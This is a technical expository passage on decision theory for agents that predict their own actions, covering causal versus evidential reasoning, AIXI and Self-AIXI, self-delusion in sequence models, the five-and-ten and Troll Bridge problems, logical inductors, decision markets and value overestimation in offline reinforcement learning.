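In causal inference, the difference between 9% and 99% is the difference between seeing and doing. Seeing means learning that a variable has a certain value, while doing means setting it from outside. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both for a world with a hidden state $s$ that can influence the action $a$ as well as the percept $e$:

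$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from Judea Pearl. An intervention deletes the factor $P(a\mid s)$ from the joint distribution, because the hidden state $s$ no longer determines the action, and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the example above, $s$ is whichever of A and B is true.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by $P(e\mid a)$ and causal decision theory by $P(e\mid\mathrm{do}(a))$. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them like cats. An agent can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and does not cause infection. The evidential agent refuses because petting is a sign of having the parasite. The causal agent ends up with less money in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars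 into a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can no longer change their contents, and it usually finds the closed one empty. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is a full answer for an agent that is part of its world.

Over many rounds, the evidential theory has two versions. An action-evidential agent, such as joint AIXI, updates on the action it is about to take, while a policy-evidential agent updates on its entire plan. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet kittens, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent does not have this evidence yet, so it pays the doctor. The distinction disappears in the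 causal theory, because an intended intervention is not evidence of anything.

However, the sequential causal agent intervenes only on its next action, and its past actions still count as evidence about the hidden state. It therefore differs from AIXI too. For the two-hypothesis example, the probability of payment is:

| Rounds without the action | AIXI's mixture | Sequential causal | Joint predictor |
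|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 22 | 99% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9999% | 99.97% |

The causal answer also depends on how we divide the uncertainty into hypotheses. If we merge A and B into one hypothesis that gives every history the same probability as before, there is only one hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues' causal formula reduces to the evidential one. The causal probability of payment, computed before the first round, then drops from 99% to 9%. A joint distribution over actions and percepts, such as $M$, therefore does not determine what would happen if someone forced an action. We also need to know which components it mixes, as we did for beliefs about a past fork in the stream.

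Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that uses the components. They turn each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its predictions of percepts, then mix these environments with their original prior weights and let only percepts change the weights. In the example, this mixture gives 99%. It also dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint predictor, so whatever the agent does, the new mixture's total loss on the percepts that occur exceeds theirs by at most a constant.

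### Self-delusion in sequence models

The joint design matters in practice because language models and other large sequence models also predict a single stream, which may include their own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that such models can wrongly treat their own actions as evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who always knows where the prize is, so the opened box contains the prize in every recording. The model therefore predicts perfectly what the expert will find. When the model has to open a box itself without knowing where the prize is, it imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2. If it then conditions on its choice, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in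 the box it picked. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the correct probability, 1/2.

In a longer task, the delusion can outweigh contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit in which the best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. When the model pulls an arm and conditions on the pull, that arm's odds of being the best relative to any particular other arm rise by a factor of 6. If the arm then doesn't pay, the odds fall by a factor of 3, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

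They ran each version three times for twenty rounds. With conditioning, one run found the best arm and the other two settled mainly on worse ones. With interventions, only the payments changed the odds, and all three runs mostly pulled the best arm by the end. Three runs is a small sample, but the factors of 6 and 3 show why the failure is systematic. Acting on the interventional probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling.

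The same error can occur in conversation. If a language model writes a guess that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and then makes its next prediction as if someone who had read the menu wrote that sentence, it is using its own guess as evidence that the guess is right. Training a new model on such text would reinforce the error. But conditioning is harmless if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and the observations, or if the observations soon reveal that factor. For example, recordings of an expert playing a board game may show everything the expert knew.

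To correct the delusion, a model needs information about which parts of its history it produced and what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that supplies this information indirectly. The model takes its own action, the expert then reveals the action they would have taken, and training penalizes the model for having given the expert's action a low probability. The expert must therefore be present during training. With recordings alone, the model may take an action that is not in the recording, and another recording that includes that action may come from a task with a different hidden factor. More recordings do not remove this problem, which Ortega and colleagues leave unsolved.

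AIXI avoids the delusion because its actions are inputs. This protects it only from drawing false conclusions from its own behavior. In the prize example, AIXI's mixture would correctly give each box a probability of 1/2 if its prior treated them equally, but its only information about the unopened box would come from the prior and the contents of the opened one.

### Actions that no program can compute

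For a joint predictor, Solomonoff's theorem requires a computable distribution over the entire history, including actions. Joint AIXI's policy is not computable, because it maximizes over predictions that no program can compute exactly. So even in a computable environment, the history comes from a process outside the predictor's hypotheses, and the theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee for such actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

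The comparison uses the simplest interesting environment, in which the reward always equals the action bit. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so by dominance its total loss on the rewards is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits for any sequence of actions. For some sequences of actions, the joint predictor's total loss is infinite, because the product of the probabilities it gives to the actual rewards tends to zero. The proof reuses the sequence of repeated bits on which unnormalized $M$ fails. Normalization helps here too. By the theorem on selected bits, the normalized joint predictor's probability for the actual percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

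These results do not show that joint AIXI performs badly, because the harmful sequence of actions comes from an adversary and joint AIXI might never choose it. Wyeth and Hutter also leave this question open. Even the positive result concerns only the percept that follows the action taken, so it would not settle what the agent believes about the actions it did not take.

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch by widening the class of hypotheses so that it can include the agent's own policy. There is then no longer a reason to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary chose them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) pairs action-evidential decision theory with a version of Solomonoff induction that uses such an oracle. The standard convergence theorem then applies to histories the agent produces, but still not to those it avoids.

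AIXI's definition has a related gap. It need not determine what AIXI does after an action it would never choose, because an optimal policy has to be optimal only after histories it can produce. Suppose a hardware fault turns a 0 that AIXI chose into a 1. If the agent records the 1, every environment in its mixture receives a 1 as input, and the agent learns from the accident as it would from any other test. But because AIXI's choices are deterministic, an implementation could save memory by recomputing past actions from the percepts. It would then give every environment a 0 as input and interpret the result of the 1 as a strange response to a 0. The two versions behave identically until the first fault, but only the version that records its actions can learn about actions it did not choose.

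### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the world. It updates a mixture $\xi$ over environments only on percepts, and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies only on actions. AIXI plans its whole future, while Self-AIXI chooses the action that would be best now if it afterward behaved as $\zeta$ predicts. After $\zeta$ updates on that action, the next choice improves on a slightly better prediction of the agent's own behavior. In experiments with practical approximations, self-prediction did better than planning in three environments and equally well in two.

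The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected reward under its own mixture $\xi$ approaches that of the best policy under $\xi$. This holds on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in any environment in the class. The theorem assumes that the agent's own policy is among the policies that $\zeta$ mixes and that the agent is "sensible off-policy".

This second assumption concerns actions the agent doesn't take. The gap is the difference between the best attainable value and the value of the agent's predicted behavior. From some time on, the expected gap after the worst possible next action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected gap after the agent's usual next action, where $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a deviation may increase the gap by at most 11%. The proof needs this assumption to extend one step of planning to many. If the agent's next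 action falls short of the best one-step choice by at most $\beta$, the current gap is at most $\beta$ plus $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ times the next step's gap. Since $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ is below 1, the gap stays below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. As $\zeta$ gets better at predicting the agent, $\beta$ tends to zero.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the condition's counterpart for joint agents fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the case of most interest here. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supports the other assumption by using a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

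Even with both assumptions, the theorem compares values under $\xi$, which may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. To show that Self-AIXI earns as much as AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues also assume, without proof, that on Self-AIXI's histories $\xi$ comes to predict correctly what would happen under AIXI's policy. This is a form of off-policy prediction. Matching AIXI would not solve the problem, since AIXI itself may stop exploring. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also cautions that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to gather correct data about the world.

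### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* returns to a single mixture for actions and percepts. Its agents, like joint AIXI, condition on each action before they predict the result. Unlike joint AIXI, the framework provides classes of universes that include the agents themselves. One construction uses reflective oracles. The other uses a predictor that the programs in its own class can consult, but it limits the agent to a finite planning depth.

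If the true universe has a positive weight, the joint predictions merge with the truth along the histories that occur, including predictions made just after the agent chooses an action. The implications for predictions about another action depend on how likely the agent was to choose it, as with rare branches. This result implies nothing about predictions for an action the agent never takes.

Conditioning on such an action also requires that the mixture give it a positive probability, a condition the framework calls a "grain of uncertainty". Including a universe that produces random symbols satisfies this condition, but the predicted probability of an untaken action can still tend to zero. The framework then defines beliefs conditional on that action through a sequence of models that still allow it, and the result depends on the sequence. Suppose two agents always cooperate, and two different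 sequences of models both approach this behavior. If the models in the first sequence allow a small chance that both agents defect together, then in the limit one agent's defection implies that the other defects. If the models in the second sequence instead give each agent a small, independent chance of defecting, then when one defects, the other almost certainly still cooperates.

The framework's main example uses two identical agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds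 if its opponent did too.

After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other agent is a copy are $\alpha$ to $(1-\alpha)m_k$, because a copy was certain to match and an independent agent matched with probability $m_k$. Cooperation has the higher expected reward once a copy is more likely than not, so the agents switch to cooperating as soon as $m_k<\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, which makes the threshold 1/9. If permanent defection has prior probability 0.05, $m_k$ eventually falls below the threshold and both agents cooperate from then on. If the prior probability is 0.2, they defect forever.

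In this example, agents become confident about the result of cooperating before either has tried it. Their evidence is the record of matching moves. AIXI could use the same evidence if its mixture included the environment "the other player copies my move", and in the framework such an agent switches at the same kind of threshold. The designs differ in how natural the required prior is. Two copies of one program take roughly half as many bits to describe as two unrelated programs, which favors a large $\alpha$ for the joint predictor. An environment that copies the agent's move within the same round misrepresents the causal structure of the game, so giving it much weight is harder to justify.

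Whether the confident belief is correct again depends on whether we observe the action or intervene to set it. As long as both agents run the same program on the same history, "if I cooperate, so will the other" is true. But if someone changes one agent's move to defection after both have settled on cooperation, the other still cooperates in that round. The belief "if I defect, so will the other" is therefore false under this intervention, although it is true when the shared program itself chooses defection.

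In general environments, neither design guarantees correct beliefs about untaken actions in either sense. One can prove within the framework that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are joint mixtures under which every agent's policy looks optimal and no observation contradicts the agent's beliefs. The same holds for action-conditional mixtures. Both kinds of mixture can include the hell of a dogmatic prior.

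Random exploration helps both designs and makes their predictions more similar. If a random device makes the agent take the unusual action in 1% of rounds, hypotheses that predict a very different rate lose weight. The remaining hypotheses assign the action nearly the same probability, whether or not they predict a good result from it. Seeing the agent take the action is then almost no evidence for one of these hypotheses over another, but both predictors can use the result as evidence.

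## Thought experiments about agents that predict their own actions

### The anvil problem

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, but the calculation that turns percepts into actions takes place outside that environment. A machine that ran something like AIXI would be part of the world it predicts, and a falling anvil could crush it. *Anvil Problem*, an entry in an AI safety forum's wiki, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens".

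AIXI's planning formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, so it assumes that AIXI will still be there to pick the best action, working from a complete record of the past. No program in the mixture can change that assumption. The forum post *The Problem with AIXI* describes how AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells, but would stay confident that damage to its body never corrupts its memories. If a blow changed a stored 0 to a 1, every hypothesis would have to explain the 1 as something that really happened.

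AIXI's hypotheses can still assign a probability to its percepts ending, which Martin and colleagues interpreted as death. They can also describe an environment that stops responding to actions. AIXI might have good evidence for such a belief. Suppose a falling brick has destroyed one of its cameras, and it has seen another robot stop sending signals after being crushed by an anvil. The law "crushed machines stop sending signals" also applies to AIXI, and it has a higher prior probability than the same law with an exception for AIXI's body. AIXI can't become more confident by testing the law on itself, because it would receive no data after being crushed.

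The charge also concerns AIXI's behavior. *The Problem with AIXI* describes Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. Critics answer that punishment is too late once the anvil has fallen. But the earlier punishments are evidence that dropping it would lower the reward, because "damage to the body lowers the reward" is a shorter rule than "lifting an anvil lowers the reward, but dropping it on one's head brings a reward of 1 forever". If the second rule takes ten more bits and AIXI currently earns 0.6 per step, it expects about 0.001 per step from dropping the anvil and leaves it alone. A different universal machine could reverse the odds, so this doesn't prove that AIXI is safe, but it does show that Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't follow from AIXI's definition. The prediction fits the strongly optimal agents better, because they have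 to try everything.

Defenders of AIXI also point out that people who believed in a soul separate from the body have mostly avoided falling objects. This is a fair reply to the anvil problem, but it helps less with an agent that can edit its own memory or rewire its own processor, because that agent has to plan for the kind of change that AIXI cannot represent.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that models itself as part of the world can represent such changes, but it may also be able to work out its own next action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency* to show why this causes trouble. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and that of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the 5 yields more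 than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

There should be no such proof, yet with enough time the agent finds one and takes the 5. Let $A$ be the agent's choice, $U$ the payout, and $P$ the statement

$$(A=5\rightarrow U=5)\ \text{ and }\ (A=10\rightarrow U=0).$$

The arrow has its usual meaning in logic, so the second half of $P$ is false only if the agent takes the 10 and gets something other than 0. In particular, the second half is true whenever the agent does not take the 10. The argument also uses Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$.

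1. Suppose that there is a proof of $P$.
2. The agent's search finds the proof, and the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
5. $P$ would therefore be true if it were provable. The agent's formal system can verify this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$.
6. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

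Demski and Garrabrant call the belief about the 10 a spurious counterfactual. Unlike the two-arm agent, which avoided the risky arm because it did not know the arm's reward, this agent has no uncertainty about its world. It takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would yield nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. A longer proof search does not correct the mistake, since the agent takes the 10 only if its search is too short to find the proof.

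A different agent could search for any proofs about the results of its actions, starting with the shortest. It would take the 10 here, because "the 10 pays 10" has a very short proof. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they get only a little longer when the universe becomes harder to analyze. If the simple universe is replaced by a complicated program that does the same thing, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

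Probabilities do not remove the problem either. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, its expected payout given that it takes the 10 is zero divided by zero. If it has some doubt, the expected payout is well defined but not necessarily sensible. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it does go right, it is probably malfunctioning, which would have many other bad consequences. This is accurate for a damaged agent, but if it is the agent's only reason for going left, the agent will never use the path on the right, however good it is.

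### Logical inductors and void bets

Many questions about programs are too hard to settle by proof in the time available. A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues devised, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove or refute them. It works like a market in which computer programs, called traders, buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement turns out to be true. The price of a share is the inductor's probability for the statement. By definition, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" has to settle near 10%, because some trader could exploit any other price. *Universal Inductors* defines a version for infinite strings of bits, which is closer to Solomonoff's setting.

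This requirement barely constrains beliefs about an action the agent does not take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Garrabrant with observing that an agent therefore cannot simply maximize expected reward under an inductor's probabilities.

Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, with rewards of 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. A bet on the reward from the 10 is a conditional contract, so everyone gets their money back if the agent doesn't take the 10. Now let one trader start with most of the market's wealth and sell contracts on the 10 at a price near 0. The market price is then about 0 for the 10 and, correctly, 0.5 for the 5. The agent takes the 5, which voids the contracts on the 10, and the trader can do the same the next day. Another trader who knows that the contracts are worth 1 could buy them but would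 only get refunds, so nobody can profit from the wrong price and it can stay wrong forever.

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a later forum post, corrects this argument. In the standard algorithm, once a proof of a statement appears, traders can buy as many shares in it as they like. If a proof appears that the 10 pays 10, some small trader can place a bet so large that the rich trader no longer matters, and the agent takes the 10. This does not reliably fix the problem, because it allows a proof about an action to bring that action about, which is what Löb's theorem needs. The post states a strong suspicion that the order in which proofs arrive could lead any given inductor to settle on either bill. It also describes a modified inductor that limits the size of each bet, so that arguments with a rich trader work again. The modified version is technically not a logical inductor, but it keeps all the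 good properties of one.

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen instead gives each trader a possible action as input, and the trader bets on what would follow from it. The market therefore makes separate predictions for every action, without conditioning on an event of probability zero. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, and the market then evaluates the traders only on their bets for that action. So while the agent keeps taking the 5, traders who disagree only about the 10 stay equally wealthy, just as copy and switch kept their prior odds. Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a baseline and thinks it probably still has spurious counterfactuals.

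### When exploring differs from choosing

If the agent sometimes takes the 10 at random, a trader who sells contracts on it too cheaply loses money each time and eventually runs out. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat the exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Making the agent switch to another action whenever it is too sure of what it will do prevents such predictions.

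Even unpredictable exploration shows an agent only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. A theft that results from random exploration may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-time anomaly. The agent could learn from such thefts that stealing is profitable. But if it made stealing its normal behavior, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

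A variation on the five-and-ten problem illustrates the difference numerically. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus 100 dollars times the probability its own inductor assigned beforehand to it taking the 5. To explore, it takes the bill it doesn't prefer in 1% of rounds. The bonus in each round is fixed before the agent acts, so taking the 10 always earns five dollars more than taking the 5 would have, and the agent learns to prefer the 10. The inductor's probability for the 5 then falls to about 1%, and the agent earns about 11 dollars in an ordinary round. If it had kept preferring the 5, it would have earned about 104. Exploring correctly taught the agent which bill earns more in each round, but it can't learn from any single round what a different habit would earn.

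### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent uses its own logic to conclude that a harmless action would be disastrous. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat in *Troll Bridge*. The agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay put for 0. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove and takes the action with the highest expected utility, staying put if tied. It also follows a "chicken rule" that makes it immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. If the agent's logic is consistent, this rule prevents it from proving what it will do, which blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The troll considers the agent dumb if it crosses because of the chicken rule.

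Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10. The agent can verify that if it can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10. It never crosses, although it would get 10 if its reason for crossing were that crossing had the higher expected utility.

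The agent has a legitimate reason to doubt that crossing is safe. If its logic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that it would not cross, and the chicken rule would then make it cross. But the agent doesn't weigh this small risk against the gain, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. It would not cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

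Random exploration does not help if the troll also considers an exploratory crossing dumb, because every such crossing then ends in an explosion. The same proof works, with exploration as a second possible reason for crossing. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop crossing.

A learner that does not reason about proofs can do better. If it starts optimistic about crossing, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts pessimistic, it crosses only to explore, and every crossing confirms its pessimism. Demski considers this a different problem, because the outcome depends on the learner's prior, while the logical agent becomes certain of the explosion whatever its prior.

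One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane. In the original version, the agent acts only on proofs, and it could cross only if it had proved something that implies its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent would be right to expect an explosion if it crossed. Demski concedes that this version is debatable, but holds that an agent should not evaluate an action by assuming that it must be insane to take it. A chess player who did this might reject a queen sacrifice without examining the move, reasoning that only weak players give up their queen and that a weak player would ruin the attack that follows. Demski's reply is convincing in the probabilistic version, where the agent could accept a small risk.

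Demski describes the result as a catch-22. Agents without the chicken rule are vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but adding the rule makes them vulnerable to Troll Bridge. *Passing Troll Bridge* uses the modified inductor to construct one escape, which its author calls a hack. A rich trader buys contracts on a successful crossing whenever they become too cheap. The trader usually profits, because nearly all deliberate crossings succeed. Because bets are limited in size, a proof of the explosion would not force the market to assign it a high probability, so the step that Löb's theorem requires fails and the agent keeps crossing. The argument assumes that news about crossings arrives without bias, and it relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls.

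### Testing promised rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what an untaken action would have paid. Their "boundedly rational inductive agent" faces a new decision in every round. It chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory does not define rewards for the other options. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for it. It has to meet two conditions:

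- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the total shortfall of rewards below promises in the tests so far must grow without limit.

An agent that always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5 fails the second condition. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" predicts a reward higher than the agent's estimate in every round, and every test of it would bring exactly that reward. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often. After that, its estimate has to be 1, and to avoid overestimating, it has to take the 10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The agent has to test the hypothesis even if it has a proof that the 10 pays nothing.

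Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis receives an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even one with a poor record can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

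The wait can be long. In one of their examples, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and only the second recommends the 10. After four rounds the second has enough wealth to outbid the first, and a single success makes it rich enough to keep winning. If the hypothesis that recommends the 10 is instead tenth on the list, and those in between promise nothing, it has to wait about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ reduces this to about 660 rounds, but permits more overestimation along the way.

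The approach also handles problems where an option's value depends on whether the agent chooses it. In the "Simplified Adversarial Offer", one option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The inductive agent instead learns to take the first option, because the second pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

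Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more another choice would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard can favor an agent that earns less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent picks option one with probability $p$. Option one is worth $1/4+p/2$, and option two is worth $p/4$ more. An agent that always picks option one earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option two is worth 1. An agent that always picks option two has no regret but earns only 0.25.

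The theory considers only the reward in the current round, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. Its requirement to test hypotheses is dangerous in a world with traps, because the agent would have to test a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for dropping the anvil. The two conditions also don't determine whether an agent crosses in Troll Bridge. If every test crossing ends in an explosion, an agent that crosses only to test can satisfy them, but so can an agent that deliberately crosses in nearly every round and estimates a reward of 1.

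### Forecasts about options nobody chooses

Economists encountered the problem of void bets when they designed markets to advise decision makers. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager runs a market on each developer and cancels the bets on the one who is not hired. The markets currently give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing for improving the forecast about A. The expert does better by raising A's figure to 70% and pushing B's below it. The manager then hires A, so the expert is rewarded for correcting A's figure and the false forecast about B is never scored.

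Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. If the manager will certainly not choose an option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so they cannot each expect strictly more from reporting their own belief than from reporting the other's.

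If every option has some chance of being chosen, the manager can divide each score by the probability of the option that was chosen. If the manager has a 1% chance of hiring the less promising developer, the score for a forecast about that developer is multiplied by 100. An expert's expected payment is then the same as if the manager could observe both outcomes. But the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, and as the probability of doing so approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. The error bound for exploring agents also contained the reciprocal of a probability.

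Some schemes ask experts for less than a forecast of each option's consequences. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* also considers experts who recommend an option, much like the hypotheses of Oesterheld and colleagues. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts to forecast an observable proxy for each option's consequences, which allows the decision maker to pick the best option every time. For the developers, the proxy might be performance on a short trial assignment. The manager could score forecasts about both trials, but couldn't test whether a good trial would have led to a finished project for the developer who didn't get the job.

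### Does an untaken action have a true outcome?

Beliefs about an untaken action can converge to the truth only if there is a truth about it. In a deterministic world that contains the agent's program, "this program takes the 10" may be false in the same way as "7 is an even number". If so, every logical conditional that begins with it is true, including both "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get 10". The five-and-ten agent's mistake is to base its choice on such conditionals, which cannot distinguish between the two payoffs when the agent does not take the 10.

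The answer seems obvious to someone outside the problem, who can replace the agent with a program that takes the 10 and see that the universe pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this answer depends mostly on the substitution. Whoever describes the problem has already divided the universe into the agent and everything else, but an agent inside the universe cannot observe that division. There can also be more than one way to make it. For the two identical agents in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from defecting depends on whether a defector replaces one copy of the program or both.

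A skeptic can conclude that untaken actions have no true outcomes, and the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that an agent can learn to choose well without them. The Simplified Adversarial Offer also supports the skeptic. Its definition makes the second option worth 1 on every day the agent doesn't choose it, but an agent that believed this and chose the option would get 0. The belief that the option pays 0 is correct whenever the agent tests it by choosing the option, even though it contradicts the definition on every other day.

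Demski and Garrabrant are not satisfied with this conclusion, because even if agents invent their counterfactuals, intelligent agents do something in the real world to make decisions, and nobody has explained what. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) explores a compromise in which the agent would keep its counterfactual beliefs separate from its conditional probabilities. The two would have to agree in real situations but could differ in some hypothetical ones, such as a crossing of Troll Bridge that never takes place. Demski had not found a concrete construction.

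The dispute matters more in some cases than in others. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the $10 yields ten dollars whether the agent's action is forced, its program is replaced or it explores at random, so an agent that expects 0 is wrong by any of these standards. In the security guard case, the standards give different answers, because a forced theft may go unpunished, while an agent disposed to steal loses the job. If someone ran the corresponding test often enough, a predictor could learn the effect of a forced theft or the separate effect of being disposed to steal.

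People can choose well even when their beliefs about the alternative are absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take a $10 bill rather than a $5 bill. When considering the $5, they might think, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is strange, but it still makes the $5 look worse than the $10. The formal agent's prediction about taking the $10 is just as strange, but it makes the $10 look worse than the $5.

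## Experiments on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from recorded behavior, without any new trials. For example, a hospital might want to use its records of doses and outcomes to find a better dosing policy without experimenting on patients. The learner receives a fixed list of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each meaning that someone in state $s$ took action $a$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. To improve on the recorded behavior, it has to judge actions that the records may not contain.

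Learners trained on fixed datasets usually assume that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, which lets them draw conclusions about sequences that never occurred. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the learner can infer that it could go from A to C. Researchers call this stitching. AIXI's mixture also contains environments in which an agent that came from A cannot reach C, and AIXI's only reason to give them less weight is that their descriptions are longer.

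### How maximization selects errors

Many offline methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts well afterward. Q-learning repeatedly moves the estimate for each recorded transition toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Suppose there is one state with three actions, all of which lead back to it, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The data contain only action A, which gives a reward of 0.5. Actions B and C would each give a reward of 0.3. Taking A forever is worth 5, and taking B or C once before returning to A is worth 4.8. The learner must guess the values of B and C. Suppose each guess is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, so it is either 6.8 or 2.8.

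These errors average zero, but the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. With probability 3/4, at least one of B and C has an estimate of 6.8, and the learner chooses it. It then receives a reward of 0.3 at every step, which gives a value of 3 instead of 5. With ten unrecorded actions instead of two, the probability of such a mistake rises to 99.9%.

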